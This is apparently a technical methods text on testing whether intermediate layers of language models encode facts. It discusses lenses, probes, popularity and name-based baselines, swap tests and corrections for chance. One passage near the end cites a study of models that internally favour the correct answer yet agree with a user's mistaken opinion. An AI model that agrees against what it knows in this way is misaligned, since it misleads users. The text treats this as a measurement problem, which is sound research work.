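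Co-occurrence predicts accuracy well, but it is a poor baseline for luck. A model learns that Dublin is the capital of Ireland partly from passages that mention both, so subtracting the accuracy that co-occurrence predicts would erase genuine learning, just as with subject popularity. The count also rises when the answer is common everywhere. To separate these effects, the tester can compare the number of joint mentions with the number expected by chance. With $M$ passages in total, $n(s)$ mentioning the subject, $n(a)$ mentioning the answer and $n(s,a)$ mentioning both, the pointwise mutual information is

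$$\text{PMI}(s,a) = \log_2 \frac{n(s,a)\,M}{n(s)\,n(a)}$$

Suppose a corpus has 10 million passages, of which 1,000 mention a certain writer and 100,000 mention London. By chance, about 10 passages would mention both. If 160 do, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\log_2 16$, or 4 bits. A high PMI means that the two appear together more often than their separate frequencies predict, but not that the writer was born in London. She may only have worked there, and a layer could still produce "London" by association in response to a question about her birthplace.

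### Popularity across the layers

In *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024) used PopQA and five Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to measure how popularity relates to the predictions of intermediate layers. Within each relation, they took batches of 50 questions at different levels of popularity, wrote each question in ten ways, and put 16 solved examples of the same relation in the prompt. After each layer, they decoded the hidden state and measured the surprisal of the correct answer's first token.

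The correct token's surprisal fell at earlier layers for popular questions than for less popular ones. In most models and popularity groups, it rose again in the final layers, so the token became less probable shortly before the output.

This could mean that the model retrieves popular facts sooner, but guessing popular answers could produce the same pattern. Bajpai and colleagues define a question's popularity as the average of the page views for its subject and its answer. If the subject is an obscure person whose page has 1,000 views and the answer is the United States, whose page has 1 million, the average is 500,500, almost entirely because of the answer. The most popular batch could therefore contain many questions with easily guessed answers. The 16 examples may add to the effect, because an answer that is common for a relation is likely to appear among them. Splitting the same questions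 once by subject views and once by answer views would help distinguish the two explanations.

The paper describes decoding with the matrix that turns input tokens into embeddings, but Llama-2 uses a different matrix for its output. If the researchers did use the input matrix, their early-layer curves are not comparable with logit lens results.

The study's main results are also surprisals and probabilities, which do not show how often the correct token ranked first. Calderon et al. and Gottesman et al. compared popularity only with final answers. The main results of these three studies therefore don't show how early-layer accuracy varies with popularity, and a tester who wants to know will have to measure it for the model in question.

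### The depth of single-token facts

Gupta and colleagues studied when facts appear by using the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the answer to a question ranked first. Their questions came from MQuAKE, a set of about 9,200 facts. For one-token answers, the average was around layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama3-8B. These averages include only questions the model went on to answer correctly, 1,397 for Pythia and 1,868 for Llama.

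The researchers chose correct answers because it is hard to tell where a wrong answer ends, or whether the model is stating a fact. For example, the model might continue "The capital of USA is" with "the best city in the world". The choice is reasonable for a study of how correct answers develop, but it excludes every question on which an early layer is right and the final output is wrong. It also leaves out how often an early layer gives the same answer where it is incorrect, so a default such as "English" can count as an early success, just as "the" can on ordinary text.

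The average layer can also combine early guesses with much later recall. Suppose 40% of the correct answers are the default for their relation and first rank highest at layer 5, while the other 60% first rank highest at layer 22. The average is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 22, or about layer 15, although no answer first ranks highest there. Plotting the layers separately for common and uncommon answers would show this gap.

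Popularity may also explain part of the difference between short and long answers. In both models, the first token of a multi-token answer reached the top rank only around layer 25. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this token is harder to produce because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. But single-token answers also tend to be common words, and early layers may favour them for that reason. Among wrong answers, multi-token ones did not take more layers on average than single-token ones, so the difference seems to depend on which answers are included. Comparing short and long answers that are equally common would be a fairer test.

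### Reading facts with a trained probe

Researchers can train a probe to find the correct answer in a layer's hidden states, instead of decoding the layer's own prediction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* to test a theory of how models store facts. They argue that a model can store the answers to several questions about a subject in the subject's vector, as a sum of one component for each relation, so the later parts of the network only need to select the right component.

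The researchers first tested the idea on small models trained on invented facts. Each model learned facts about 4,096 subjects, and within a relation every answer belonged to exactly one subject, so no answer was more popular than any other and the majority-answer baseline scored 1 in 4,096. When the model was large enough and could adjust its embeddings, a linear probe recovered the answers almost perfectly for subjects left out of the probe's training, which answer popularity can't explain. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, the same probe did no better than chance on the left-out subjects.

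Real facts are less tidy. Ravfogel and colleagues used five open models with up to about 14 billion parameters and 42 relations, covering people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation and layer, they trained a probe to map the hidden state $s_\ell$ at the subject to $D_a$, the output-matrix row for the first token of the correct answer. The training minimised

$$1 - \cos(W_r s_\ell + b_r,\ D_a)$$

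The probe was trained on 80% of the subjects and tested on the rest, where it ranked every token in the vocabulary. For questions about people, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct token's rank) rose from 0.44 at the embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer. The best layer was typically 50–80% of the way through the model.

The researchers had compiled these facts with Claude's help, so they repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to a database of facts. In three models, the probe ranked the correct token first for 53–55% of the facts at the best layer. The majority-answer baseline scored 14–18%, which was 35–40 points lower. The probe's accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through each model.

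The excess is too large for a fixed guess to be the whole explanation, but the totals combine very different relations. In the two Llama models, the probe was right on about 85% of the questions about languages spoken and 30–35% of those about places of birth. A few languages may account for many of the answers about people in Wikipedia, so the 85% should be compared with a baseline for that relation alone.

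The T-REx test also kept only known facts, meaning those whose correct first token was among the model's three most likely predictions. This filter can favour popular answers. Suppose a model ranks "English" in its top three for every country. The filter then keeps all 30 English-speaking countries from the earlier example, but perhaps only 30 of the other 70. "English" is now correct for 50% of the questions instead of 30%, so the tester has to compute the baseline after filtering. The filter also removes most of the questions that the final layer gets wrong, so the test provides little evidence about correct information that a model fails to output.

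### Why a probe is not a lens

Both lenses decode the hidden state at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Ravfogel and colleagues instead probe the hidden state at the subject's name, where the model may not have seen the rest of the question. The choice of probe determines which attribute is read, so a birthplace probe and an occupation probe can each get an answer from the same vector, although the model is not predicting either answer at that position.

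The training target also differs. A tuned lens learns to match the model's final output, whether it is right or wrong, but the probe learns from the correct answers. It can therefore find information that the model never uses, and it can also learn which answers are common. As with a tuned lens, the best the probe can do with an uninformative hidden state is give a constant output, here a vector $b$. Let $\pi_a$ be the share of training questions with answer $a$, and $\hat D_a$ the output row for that answer scaled to length 1. The average cosine between $b$ and the targets is highest when $b$ points in the direction of

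$$\sum_a \pi_a \hat D_a$$

If the output rows are roughly at right angles, the cosine between this vector and each answer is proportional to $\pi_a$, so the most common answer ranks first. An uninformative probe then behaves like the majority-answer baseline. If the rows for several answers are similar, as they might be for "Spanish", "Portuguese" and "Italian", the default could be one of those instead. Training the probe on shuffled answers would show which answer it defaults to in practice.

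A probe that beats this baseline is evidence that the layer contains information related to the answer. It doesn't show that a lens would decode the answer from that layer. A lens may also decode an answer at the end of the prompt that a linear probe misses at the subject. The tester should report the two results separately and use only the lens result as early-layer accuracy.

### Guesses based on names

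A layer can also beat the majority-answer baseline by guessing from the subject's name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2020) argued in *E-BERT* that some of BERT's apparent factual knowledge came from such guesses, for example that a person with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian. BERT's precision fell when they removed facts that were easy to guess from names. Cao and colleagues' test can't detect these guesses, because blanking out the subject also removes the name.

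Suppose a test asks for the country of birth of 500 people. Eighty were born in Italy, all with Italian-sounding names, and another 20 people with such names were born elsewhere. A layer that answers "Italy" for all 100 Italian-sounding names is right for 80% of them. If always giving the test's most common answer scores 20%, the layer appears to beat that baseline by a wide margin. But it is only responding to the type of name, since it gets all 20 people born elsewhere wrong.

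To measure how well names alone predict the answers, the tester can train a simple classifier on the spelling of other people's names, then score it on the test questions. The tester should report this name-only baseline alongside the majority-answer baseline and calculate excess accuracy over the higher of the two.

The probes of Ravfogel and colleagues suggest another version of this control, reading the answer from the embeddings before the first layer. Much of their 0.44 score for people at this point may come from the names. But subtracting that score could be too strict, because embeddings can also hold learned facts. The researchers trained a one-layer model on sentences about real entities, and a probe on its embeddings was right 71% of the time, compared with 52% after the layer. They attribute this to the embeddings storing the answers. The classifier is the safer control because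 it uses only the spelling of the names.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, distinguish exact recall of a fact from guesswork and from predictions based on heuristics, such as going by a Swedish-sounding name. They sort the examples separately for each model, which makes sense because one model may have learned a fact that another has to guess. A tester could sort correct early-layer answers similarly by asking each question in several wordings.

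| Correct early-layer answer | Most cautious reading |
|---|---|
| Stays the same across wordings, and neither the majority answer nor the name predicts it | Possible exact recall |
| Stays the same, but the majority answer or the name predicts it | Heuristic |
| Changes with the wording | Guesswork |

These labels describe what the test can establish, which may be less than the model knows. A model may well have learned where a famous Italian was born, but if the name alone is enough to produce the same answer, the answer isn't evidence that it did. Answers that change between wordings are also an imperfect sign of guessing. For questions about screenwriters, Bajpai and colleagues found that the accuracy of final answers varied more across wordings when the question was more popular. This may be partly because a model that gets an obscure question wrong in every wording shows no variation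 in accuracy.

### A procedure for factual tests

The tester can begin by choosing questions so that each answer is correct equally often. In the language test, this could mean choosing ten countries each for English, French, Spanish and Arabic, so that any fixed guess scores 25%. If this would discard too many questions, the tester can keep them all and report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each answer. With $m$ different answers, a fixed guess then scores $1/m$. An answer with only one or two questions makes this average unreliable, so it is best to set a minimum, such as five questions for each answer. Names need a separate check, because a layer can still produce "Italian" for Italian-sounding names when the answers are balanced.

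Next, the tester groups the subjects by popularity within each relation and recomputes the baselines for each group. In this invented example, layer 16 is more accurate for more popular subjects in both models.

| Subject popularity | Majority answer | Model A, layer 16 | Model B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 14% | 14% |
| Middle | 15% | 17% | 28% |
| High | 24% | 26% | 52% |

In Model A, the excess is 2 points in every group, so the rise from 14% to 26% comes entirely from popular subjects having more predictable answers. In Model B, the excess grows from 2 to 13 to 28 points. Popular answers can't explain that growth, but the name-only baseline might if it also rises across the groups.

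A regression can then use all the layers at once and estimate the effects of both kinds of popularity together. For question $i$ at layer $\ell$, a suitable model of the log odds of a correct answer is

$$\log\frac{P_{i\ell}}{1-P_{i\ell}} = \alpha_r + u_i + \beta d_\ell + (s_0 + s_1 d_\ell)\log_{10} S_i + (a_0 + a_1 d_\ell)\log_{10} A_i$$

Here $d_\ell$ is the layer's depth, from 0 at the embeddings to 1 at the final layer. $S_i$ is the subject's popularity, and $A_i$ is the share of questions in the relation that have the same correct answer. The terms $\alpha_r$ and $u_i$ allow some relations and some individual questions to be easier than others. The question term $u_i$ is necessary because each question appears once for every layer, and treating these results as independent would make the estimates look far too precise.

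Suppose the fitted values are $s_0 = 0$, $s_1 = 0.9$, $a_0 = 1.2$ and $a_1 = -1.0$. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in each kind of popularity multiplies the odds of a correct answer.

| Depth | Subject ten times as popular | Answer ten times as common |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Three quarters | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Answer popularity matters more at the earlier layer, and subject popularity matters more at the later one. One would expect this pattern if early layers tend to give common answers and later layers retrieve facts about the subject.

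To separate the two effects, the test set needs to include obscure subjects with common answers and well-known subjects with uncommon ones. If nearly all the well-known subjects have common answers, the estimates will be unstable. The formula assumes that both effects change steadily with depth. With enough questions, it is better to estimate the effects separately at each layer.

Models may learn facts with common answers more easily, so the effect of answer popularity does not directly measure guessing. Wrong answers help distinguish guessing from recall. In the language example, the layer gave "English" for 57 of the 70 countries where another language was correct. This is strong evidence of a default answer, because a layer that had learned which countries speak English would rarely make that mistake.

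## Testing whether the early answer depends on the question

Wrong answers can reveal a layer's default, but not what a correct answer depended on. To test that, the tester can change one part of the prompt, decode the same layer again and see whether the answer changes. If the readout is a trained probe, the tester also needs to retrain it on shuffled answers.

| Test | What passing it rules out | What it leaves open |
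|---|---|---|
| Blank out the subject | The layer favours the answer just as much without a subject | Any real subject might have the same effect |
| Swap the subject | The layer favours the answer whatever the subject | The subject might bring up the answer whatever the prompt asks |
| Swap the relation | The subject alone brings up the answer | Later layers might not use the answer |
| Refit the probe on shuffled answers | The probe memorised the answers or learned which are common | The probe might guess from the subject's name |

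### Blanking out the subject

The simplest change is to replace the subject with something empty and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. For answer $a$ at layer $\ell$, the shift is

$$\text{Shift}_\ell(a) = \log p_\ell(a \mid x) - \log p_\ell(a \mid x_{\text{blank}})$$

With natural logarithms, a shift of 1 means that naming the subject makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable. Both terms must come from the same layer and lens, because default answers vary with each. The shift is the result of this test, whereas contextual calibration uses the same ratio to correct a label.

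Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, introduced a score of this form for the final outputs of GPT-2 and GPT-3. They wanted to choose between answer options when a model divides its probability among several wordings of the same answer. For example, "Whirlpool bath" may get a low probability because the model would more naturally write "Bathtub". Their score, called domain conditional pointwise mutual information, is based on the ratio

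$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

where $y$ is an option, $x$ is the full question and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short string typical of the task. For questions about causes, that string was simply "because".

The score raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On ARC Easy, another science test, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the ARC Easy answers, and the score penalises answers that are already likely without the question. A correct answer can therefore have a small shift. For example, "English" may have a small shift for the United Kingdom because the layer already favours it when the prompt names no country.

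The shift also depends on the blank prompt. Suppose layer 8 gives "Paris" a probability of 2% after "The capital of France is". These invented figures show what three blank prompts might give.

| Blank prompt | Probability of "Paris" | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0.001% | 7.6 |
| "The capital of N/A is" | 0.25% | 2.1 |
| "The capital of the country is" | 1.6% | 0.2 |

The blank prompt "is" leaves out both the relation and the country, but the shift of 7.6 comes mostly from asking for a capital. When "the country" replaces "France", the layer gives "Paris" almost as much probability as before. The prompt with "N/A" is harder to interpret because its odd wording may itself lower the probability of every city. Holtzman and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to estimate an answer's probability without context. Their estimates varied so much that they switched to task-specific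 strings.

For a factual test, the blank prompt should keep the relation and the last token, so only the subject changes. The safest approach is to choose several blank prompts in advance and report the smallest shift. The tester shouldn't search the whole vocabulary for the answer with the largest shift, because an obscure token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a shift of 6.9 and would outrank nearly every sensible answer.

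In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave BERT-base a blank prompt, which asked for a religious affiliation without naming a subject. The model gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. It also answered "Christian" for Albanians, where the dataset's answer was "Muslim". When the researchers subtracted the hidden state for the blank prompt from the one for the full prompt and decoded the difference, they got "Muslim".

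Across 41 relations, this correction had opposite effects on LAMA, where some answers are much more common than others, and on the balanced dataset from Cao and colleagues.

| Model | LAMA, before and after | Balanced set, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.1% → 32.4% | 20.0% → 24.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 51.9% → 48.4% | 27.5% → 31.9% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the losses on LAMA to answers that had been correct by luck, since most of the newly wrong predictions were on questions whose correct answer the model already favoured when given a blank prompt. That explanation fits the gains on the balanced set, where a bias toward common answers rarely helps.

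But their method is risky at early layers. They subtract final-layer hidden states, which the output step decodes without any further non-linear transformation. An intermediate hidden state must first go through the lens's normalisation, which rescales every vector to a standard size. If the states for "France" and for the blank prompt are nearly identical, normalisation magnifies the tiny difference between them, and the lens may decode it to a confident answer. Subtracting log probabilities after decoding avoids this.

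One can quickly check a whole dataset by correlating the correct answer's rank in the full prompt with its rank in the blank prompt. A layer that ignores the subject would have a correlation of 1. For final outputs, *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.26 with hand-written prompts and 0.43 with one kind of automatically tuned prompt. On wrongly answered questions, the correlation was still 0.26 with hand-written prompts but rose to 0.48 with the tuned prompts. Prompts tuned for accuracy may therefore need this check most.

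### Swapping the subject

A more natural comparison is a prompt about another real country, such as Italy. It has the same structure as the prompt about France, so the tester doesn't have to guess what an empty subject would look like.

Suppose that the log probability of answer $a$ for subject $s$ is a sum of three parts:

$$\log p_\ell(a \mid s) = \text{prior}_\ell(a) + \text{evidence}_\ell(a, s) + c_\ell(s)$$

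The prior is the layer's general preference for the answer, and the evidence is whatever the subject adds. The constant $c_\ell(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 100%, so it is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes the constant. Comparing that difference between two prompts removes the priors. For Paris ($P$), Rome ($R$), France ($F$) and Italy ($I$), the double difference is

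$$D_\ell = \log\frac{p_\ell(P \mid F)}{p_\ell(R \mid F)} - \log\frac{p_\ell(P \mid I)}{p_\ell(R \mid I)}$$

The first logarithm contains $\text{prior}_\ell(P) - \text{prior}_\ell(R)$, and so does the second. They cancel, which leaves

$$D_\ell = \big[e(P,F) - e(R,F)\big] - \big[e(P,I) - e(R,I)\big]$$

where $e$ is short for the evidence at layer $\ell$. Here are invented probabilities for an early and a later layer of a 32-layer model.

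| Layer | Country in prompt | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | France | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 8 | Italy | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 16 | France | 30% | 1% |
| 16 | Italy | 2% | 25% |

At layer 8, the double difference is ln(2.0/0.4) − ln(1.8/0.4), or about 0.1. The odds of "Paris" over "Rome" are 5 to 1 for France and 4.5 to 1 for Italy, so the seemingly correct answer for France hardly depends on the country. At layer 16, the double difference is ln(30/1) − ln(2/25), or about 5.9, which means the odds are 375 times as high for France as for Italy.

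This test detects when a layer favours "Paris" on every question, which Ruscio and Thompson's comparison with eight wrong answers can miss. It also works on questions that the final layer answers incorrectly, because the partner question can be one that the final layer answers correctly.

Both prompts should end in the same token, because if they end in "France" and "Italy", a layer can pass the test by completing word pairs. Subtracting one prompt's logits from the other's exactly cancels any fixed set of logits added by the decoding step, as in GPT-2. It cancels the constant in a tuned lens only approximately, because the lens adds that constant before normalisation.

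The priors cancel only if they are equally strong in both prompts. Suppose a layer scores "Paris" 2 logits above "Rome" for Italy, and the word "France" widens the layer's logit gaps in general, so that this one grows to 3. The double difference is then 1, even though the layer has no information about either capital. The tester can check for this by computing the double difference for "Tokyo" and "Quito" on the same two prompts. Neither city is correct for France or Italy, so a value far from zero suggests that the priors are not equally strong. Several such pairs are better than one, because the layer may score any two cities about equally, which would leave little gap to widen.

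A large double difference doesn't guarantee that both answers are right. If layer 16 gave "Paris" 20% and "Rome" 4% for Italy, the double difference would still be 1.8, but "Paris" would be the top answer for both countries. The subject would change the probabilities but not the top answer, so the tester should also report how often the preferred answer switches.

A single pair can be misleading, so it is better to average over many. Running the model once for each of 20 countries gives 190 pairs. Each country appears in 19 of them, so the pairs are not independent, and the margin of error should come from resampling countries rather than pairs. The average is easier to interpret when the countries in each pair are similarly popular.

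Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used a simpler swap with the logit lens. Their prompts required two facts, as in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They decoded the hidden state at the end of the song's description and measured the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", the singer. They then replaced the song with another, such as "Thriller". In LLaMA-2 7B, the effect was strongest at the final layer, where the original song gave the singer a higher probability than the replacement did in 71% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

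Comparing one name across two prompts cancels the prior for that name, but not the normalizing constant, which can differ between prompts. "Thriller" may make "Michael Jackson" very likely, which alone would lower the probability of "Stevie Wonder". Some of the 71% could therefore reflect competition from another singer rather than evidence for the right one. A double difference, which compares the gap between the two singers across the two prompts, would remove this effect.

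### Swapping the relation

A layer can pass the subject swap without using the rest of the question. If it favors "Paris" for any prompt about France and "Rome" for any prompt about Italy, the double difference between the two countries will be large. The tester checks for this by keeping the subject and changing the relation, for example from the capital of France to its largest port.

The same formula applies, with "Marseille" in place of "Rome" and the port question in place of the question about Italy. In this invented example, layer 16 is the layer that passed the subject swap.

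| Layer | Capital: "Paris" | Capital: "Marseille" | Port: "Paris" | Port: "Marseille" | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 2% | 28% | 2% | 0.07 |
| 24 | 60% | 1% | 5% | 40% | 6.2 |

At layer 16, the correct answer "Paris" depends on the question being about France, but hardly on whether it asks for the capital or the port. At layer 24, the answer depends on both the country and which city the question asks for.

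The two relations need answers of the same type. If the tester swaps the capital for the official language, a layer can pass the test by distinguishing only requests for cities from requests for languages. It could produce "Paris" as the city most associated with France and "French" as the language, without distinguishing a capital from a port. The answers also have to differ, so "the largest city in France" would not work as a replacement because its answer is also "Paris".

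Failing a relation swap is harder to interpret than passing it, because the model may never have learned which French port is the largest and may default to "Paris" only for that question. The replacement question should therefore be one that the final layer answers correctly, even if that layer gets the original question wrong.

Yang and colleagues also swapped relations, replacing "the singer of 'Superstition'" with phrases such as "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", which keep the song but no longer describe Stevie Wonder. In the 7B model, the original phrase gave his name a higher probability in at most 63% of cases, at layer 20, compared with 71% for swapped songs. One would expect a gap like this if part of the effect came from a general link between the song and the singer. The gap nearly disappeared in the 70B model, where the highest figures were 76% and 78%. These results concern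 the singer's name in the middle of the prompt, so they do not show when the answer at the end becomes readable.

Associations may matter even more in questions that combine several facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that the accumulated context can make the answer to a later step available at the last token, where it acts as an "intuition-like signal". The paper reports that this signal can still affect the final prediction, and that it does so more in weaker models and on questions with more steps. For "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", an early layer might favour the mother's name before the model has identified the singer.

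### Identifying the subject before finding the fact

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) provides direct evidence that early layers can identify a subject. To look for single neurons that stand for particular entities, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues gave seven models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked MLP neurons by how strongly and consistently each responded at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top-ranked neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of 200 popular entities.

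Yona and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons. When they reversed and tripled the activity of the neuron for Barack Obama, a measure of the model's recall about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

They also replaced names with the letter "X" and activated the matching neuron at that position, on top of an average state for entities. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the correct first token returned to the top five 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. The 63.3% may be somewhat too high because they chose the activation strength separately for each entity.

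The method selects neurons that respond to an entity in the same way whatever the question about it. Such a neuron can indicate that the subject is Obama, but not whether the question is about his wife or his birthplace. If activating it restores an answer about his wife, the rest of the model must have combined his identity with the relation in the prompt. An early layer can therefore pass a subject-swap test by identifying the entity, well before the model has retrieved the fact. Yona and colleagues did not decode answers layer by layer, so their study does not show at which layer the model retrieves the fact.

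Some of the neurons may respond more to names than to entities. In the results, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the researchers measured the response. But the neuron for Paris also ranked first when they wrote the city's name in other scripts, so it does not depend on one spelling.

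The early concentration is also weaker in the four models outside the Qwen family, where the top-ranked neurons were generally spread over more and deeper layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 40 neurons passed the suppression test, and activating them restored answers for 5 of the 40 corresponding entities.

### Refitting a probe on shuffled answers

Changing the prompt is not a sufficient test for a probe trained on correct answers. If an early layer encodes the subject "France", the probe can learn to map "France" to "Paris" even if the layer contains no information about capitals. The probe would also map "Italy" to "Rome", so it would pass the subject swap.

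Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for this using parts of speech. They assigned each word a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags were random, the probe could do well only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags.

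On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network is so good at memorising that its 97.3% is weak evidence about the layer.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there. If entities are similarly easy to identify in a language model's early layers, a factual probe may have the same advantage there, so each layer needs its own control.

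For a factual test, the tester shuffles the correct answers among the subjects within each relation, so that France might get "Tokyo" and Italy "Paris", but each answer stays as common as before. Each subject must keep the same shuffled answer in every wording of its question, so that the probe has a consistent pairing to memorise. The tester then trains a new probe with the same settings and scores it against the shuffled answers.

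The meaning of the result depends on which subjects are in the test set, as these invented figures show.

| Test questions | Probe trained on real answers | Probe trained on shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings about the training subjects | 92% | 85% |
| Questions about new subjects | 55% | 17% |

Much of the 92% could come from memorisation, since a probe can get 85% by memorising arbitrary answers. The shuffled probe has no memorised answers for new subjects, so it can only give a common one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the same observation about Hewitt and Liang's task, where the best strategy is to memorise the tags of known words and give the most frequent tag for the rest. The 55% is therefore stronger evidence about the layer than the 92%, and the 17% is the accuracy the probe gets by giving a common answer.

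Splitting the data by subject also keeps near-duplicates out of the test set. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took a similar precaution with probes that read a model's reasoning steps. They kept all the hidden states for a question on the same side of the split because states from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

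A layer can be informative even when a probe scores highly on shuffled answers. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was the least able of the probes compared to learn a task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that a score on random labels reflects only the probe. To memorise an answer for France, a probe has to recognise France in the hidden state, so part of the 85% reflects information in the layer. The 7-point gap on the training subjects therefore doesn't measure how many facts the layer contains.

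*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by how compactly the labels can be described using the hidden states, rather than by accuracy. Labels that are hard to learn need longer descriptions. The paper argues that this removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

A logit lens has nothing to refit, and the control for a tuned lens is the training on shuffled final distributions described earlier.

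One shuffle can give an unusually high or low score by chance, so it helps to repeat the process. By chance alone, the real probe would beat all of 99 shuffled probes about 1% of the time.

Shuffling the answers breaks the link between Italian-sounding names and Italy along with every other pattern. A probe that has learned to guess "Italy" from such names will score well on real answers for new people and badly on shuffled ones, just like a probe that reads stored facts. To test for guesses based on names, the tester still has to compare the probe with the name-only baseline.

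## Counting early correct answers without inflating them

Even with sound baselines, a study can overstate its results in how it counts correct answers. Chance inflates the number of questions that only the early layer gets right, the score of the best layer, and the number of questions answered correctly by at least one layer.

### Early right, final wrong

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a model's final layer gives the wrong answer to 400. Decoding layer 17 gives the correct answer to 45 of those 400, so a researcher might report that the model overwrote a correct answer 45 times.

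Now suppose that a constant guess is right 8% of the time. It would be right on about 32 of the 400 missed questions, which leaves an excess of 13. If each missed question is an independent draw with an 8% chance of success, the standard deviation of the count is

$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.08 \times 0.92} \approx 5.4$$

The observed 45 is therefore about 2.4 standard deviations above 32, and the probability of getting 45 or more by chance is 1.4%. If the layer was chosen in advance, this is fairly good evidence that it does better than the guess, but it doesn't show which of the 45 answers are the ones beyond the expected 32.

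The constant guess is right on 80 of the 1,000 questions, or 8%. As with label priors, this rate has to be measured on the questions the final layer misses, because their answers may be rarer or more common than those in the whole test. The expected count depends on how many of the 80 the final layer misses.

| Missed questions where the constant guess is right | Rate among the 400 | Excess if layer 17 gets 45 right |
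|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4% | 29 |
| 32 | 8% | 13 |
| 48 | 12% | −3 |

The first row is likely if the final layer does best on common answers, and in that row the overall 8% would hide most of the excess. The last row, where the layer does slightly worse than the guess, could occur if the late layers push common tokens down.

A wrong final answer also rules out one option. With four options, a random early answer that differs from the wrong final answer has a one in three chance of being right, rather than one in four. With two options, it is certain to be right. The count of overwritten answers on a two-option task is therefore the number of questions that the final layer gets wrong and the early layer answers differently, and an early layer that guessed at random would seem to recover half of the final layer's errors.

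### Choosing the best of 32 layers

The 1.4% probability no longer applies if the tester decoded all 32 layers and picked layer 17 because it had the highest count. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the probability by the number of comparisons, which raises it to more than 40%. To be significant at the 5% level, a layer chosen in advance needs 42 correct answers, and the best of 32 needs 50.

This correction is too strict when neighbouring layers give similar answers, but a shuffling test allows for that similarity. The tester shuffles the correct answers among the missed questions of each relation, without giving any question the answer that the final layer gave, since that answer is wrong. The tester then rescores all 32 layers, records the highest count, and repeats the process 1,000 times. The result is significant if at most 5% of those highest counts reach 45.

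Recording the highest count across layers in each shuffle is essential. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looks for layers that favour the correct answer before the model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. It uses 200 pairs of prompts per model and 1,000 shuffles, but compares each layer with its own 95th percentile, so about one layer in twenty would pass by chance. The study also reports how far the peak across layers exceeds the final layer's value. This excess can't be negative, so noise alone tends to make it slightly positive. In Llama-3.1-70B, the excess was zero because the peak was at the final layer. Since the measure is biased towards showing an earlier peak, that result is useful evidence against a mid-layer peak in this larger model.

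Claims that some layer beats the final one have the same weakness, because one of many layers can score higher by chance. Belrose and colleagues report such a layer for most models and tasks when the examples in the prompt are wrongly labelled. If 32 layers, including the final one, were equally accurate and made independent errors, an intermediate layer would score highest 31 times in 32, so the size of its advantage matters more than the fact that it beat the final layer.

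Selection also inflates effect sizes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared 65 medical hazard cases that Qwen 2.5 7B caught with 79 that it missed. The researchers ranked 28 layers by Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in standard deviations, and called the layers with the largest values critical. Even if there were no real difference at any layer, the largest of 28 independent values would average about 0.38 with groups of this size.

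The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of questions and score it on another. The tester picks layer 17 on the first 1,000 questions and scores only that layer on 1,000 new ones. If it gets 36 of the 400 missed questions in the new set right, the excess is 4, or 0.7 standard deviations, and the earlier 45 was probably partly luck. Splitting the original questions in half also works but makes a real effect harder to detect. An excess of 3.25 percentage points, as in the example, needs about 630 missed questions in the second set to reach three standard deviations.

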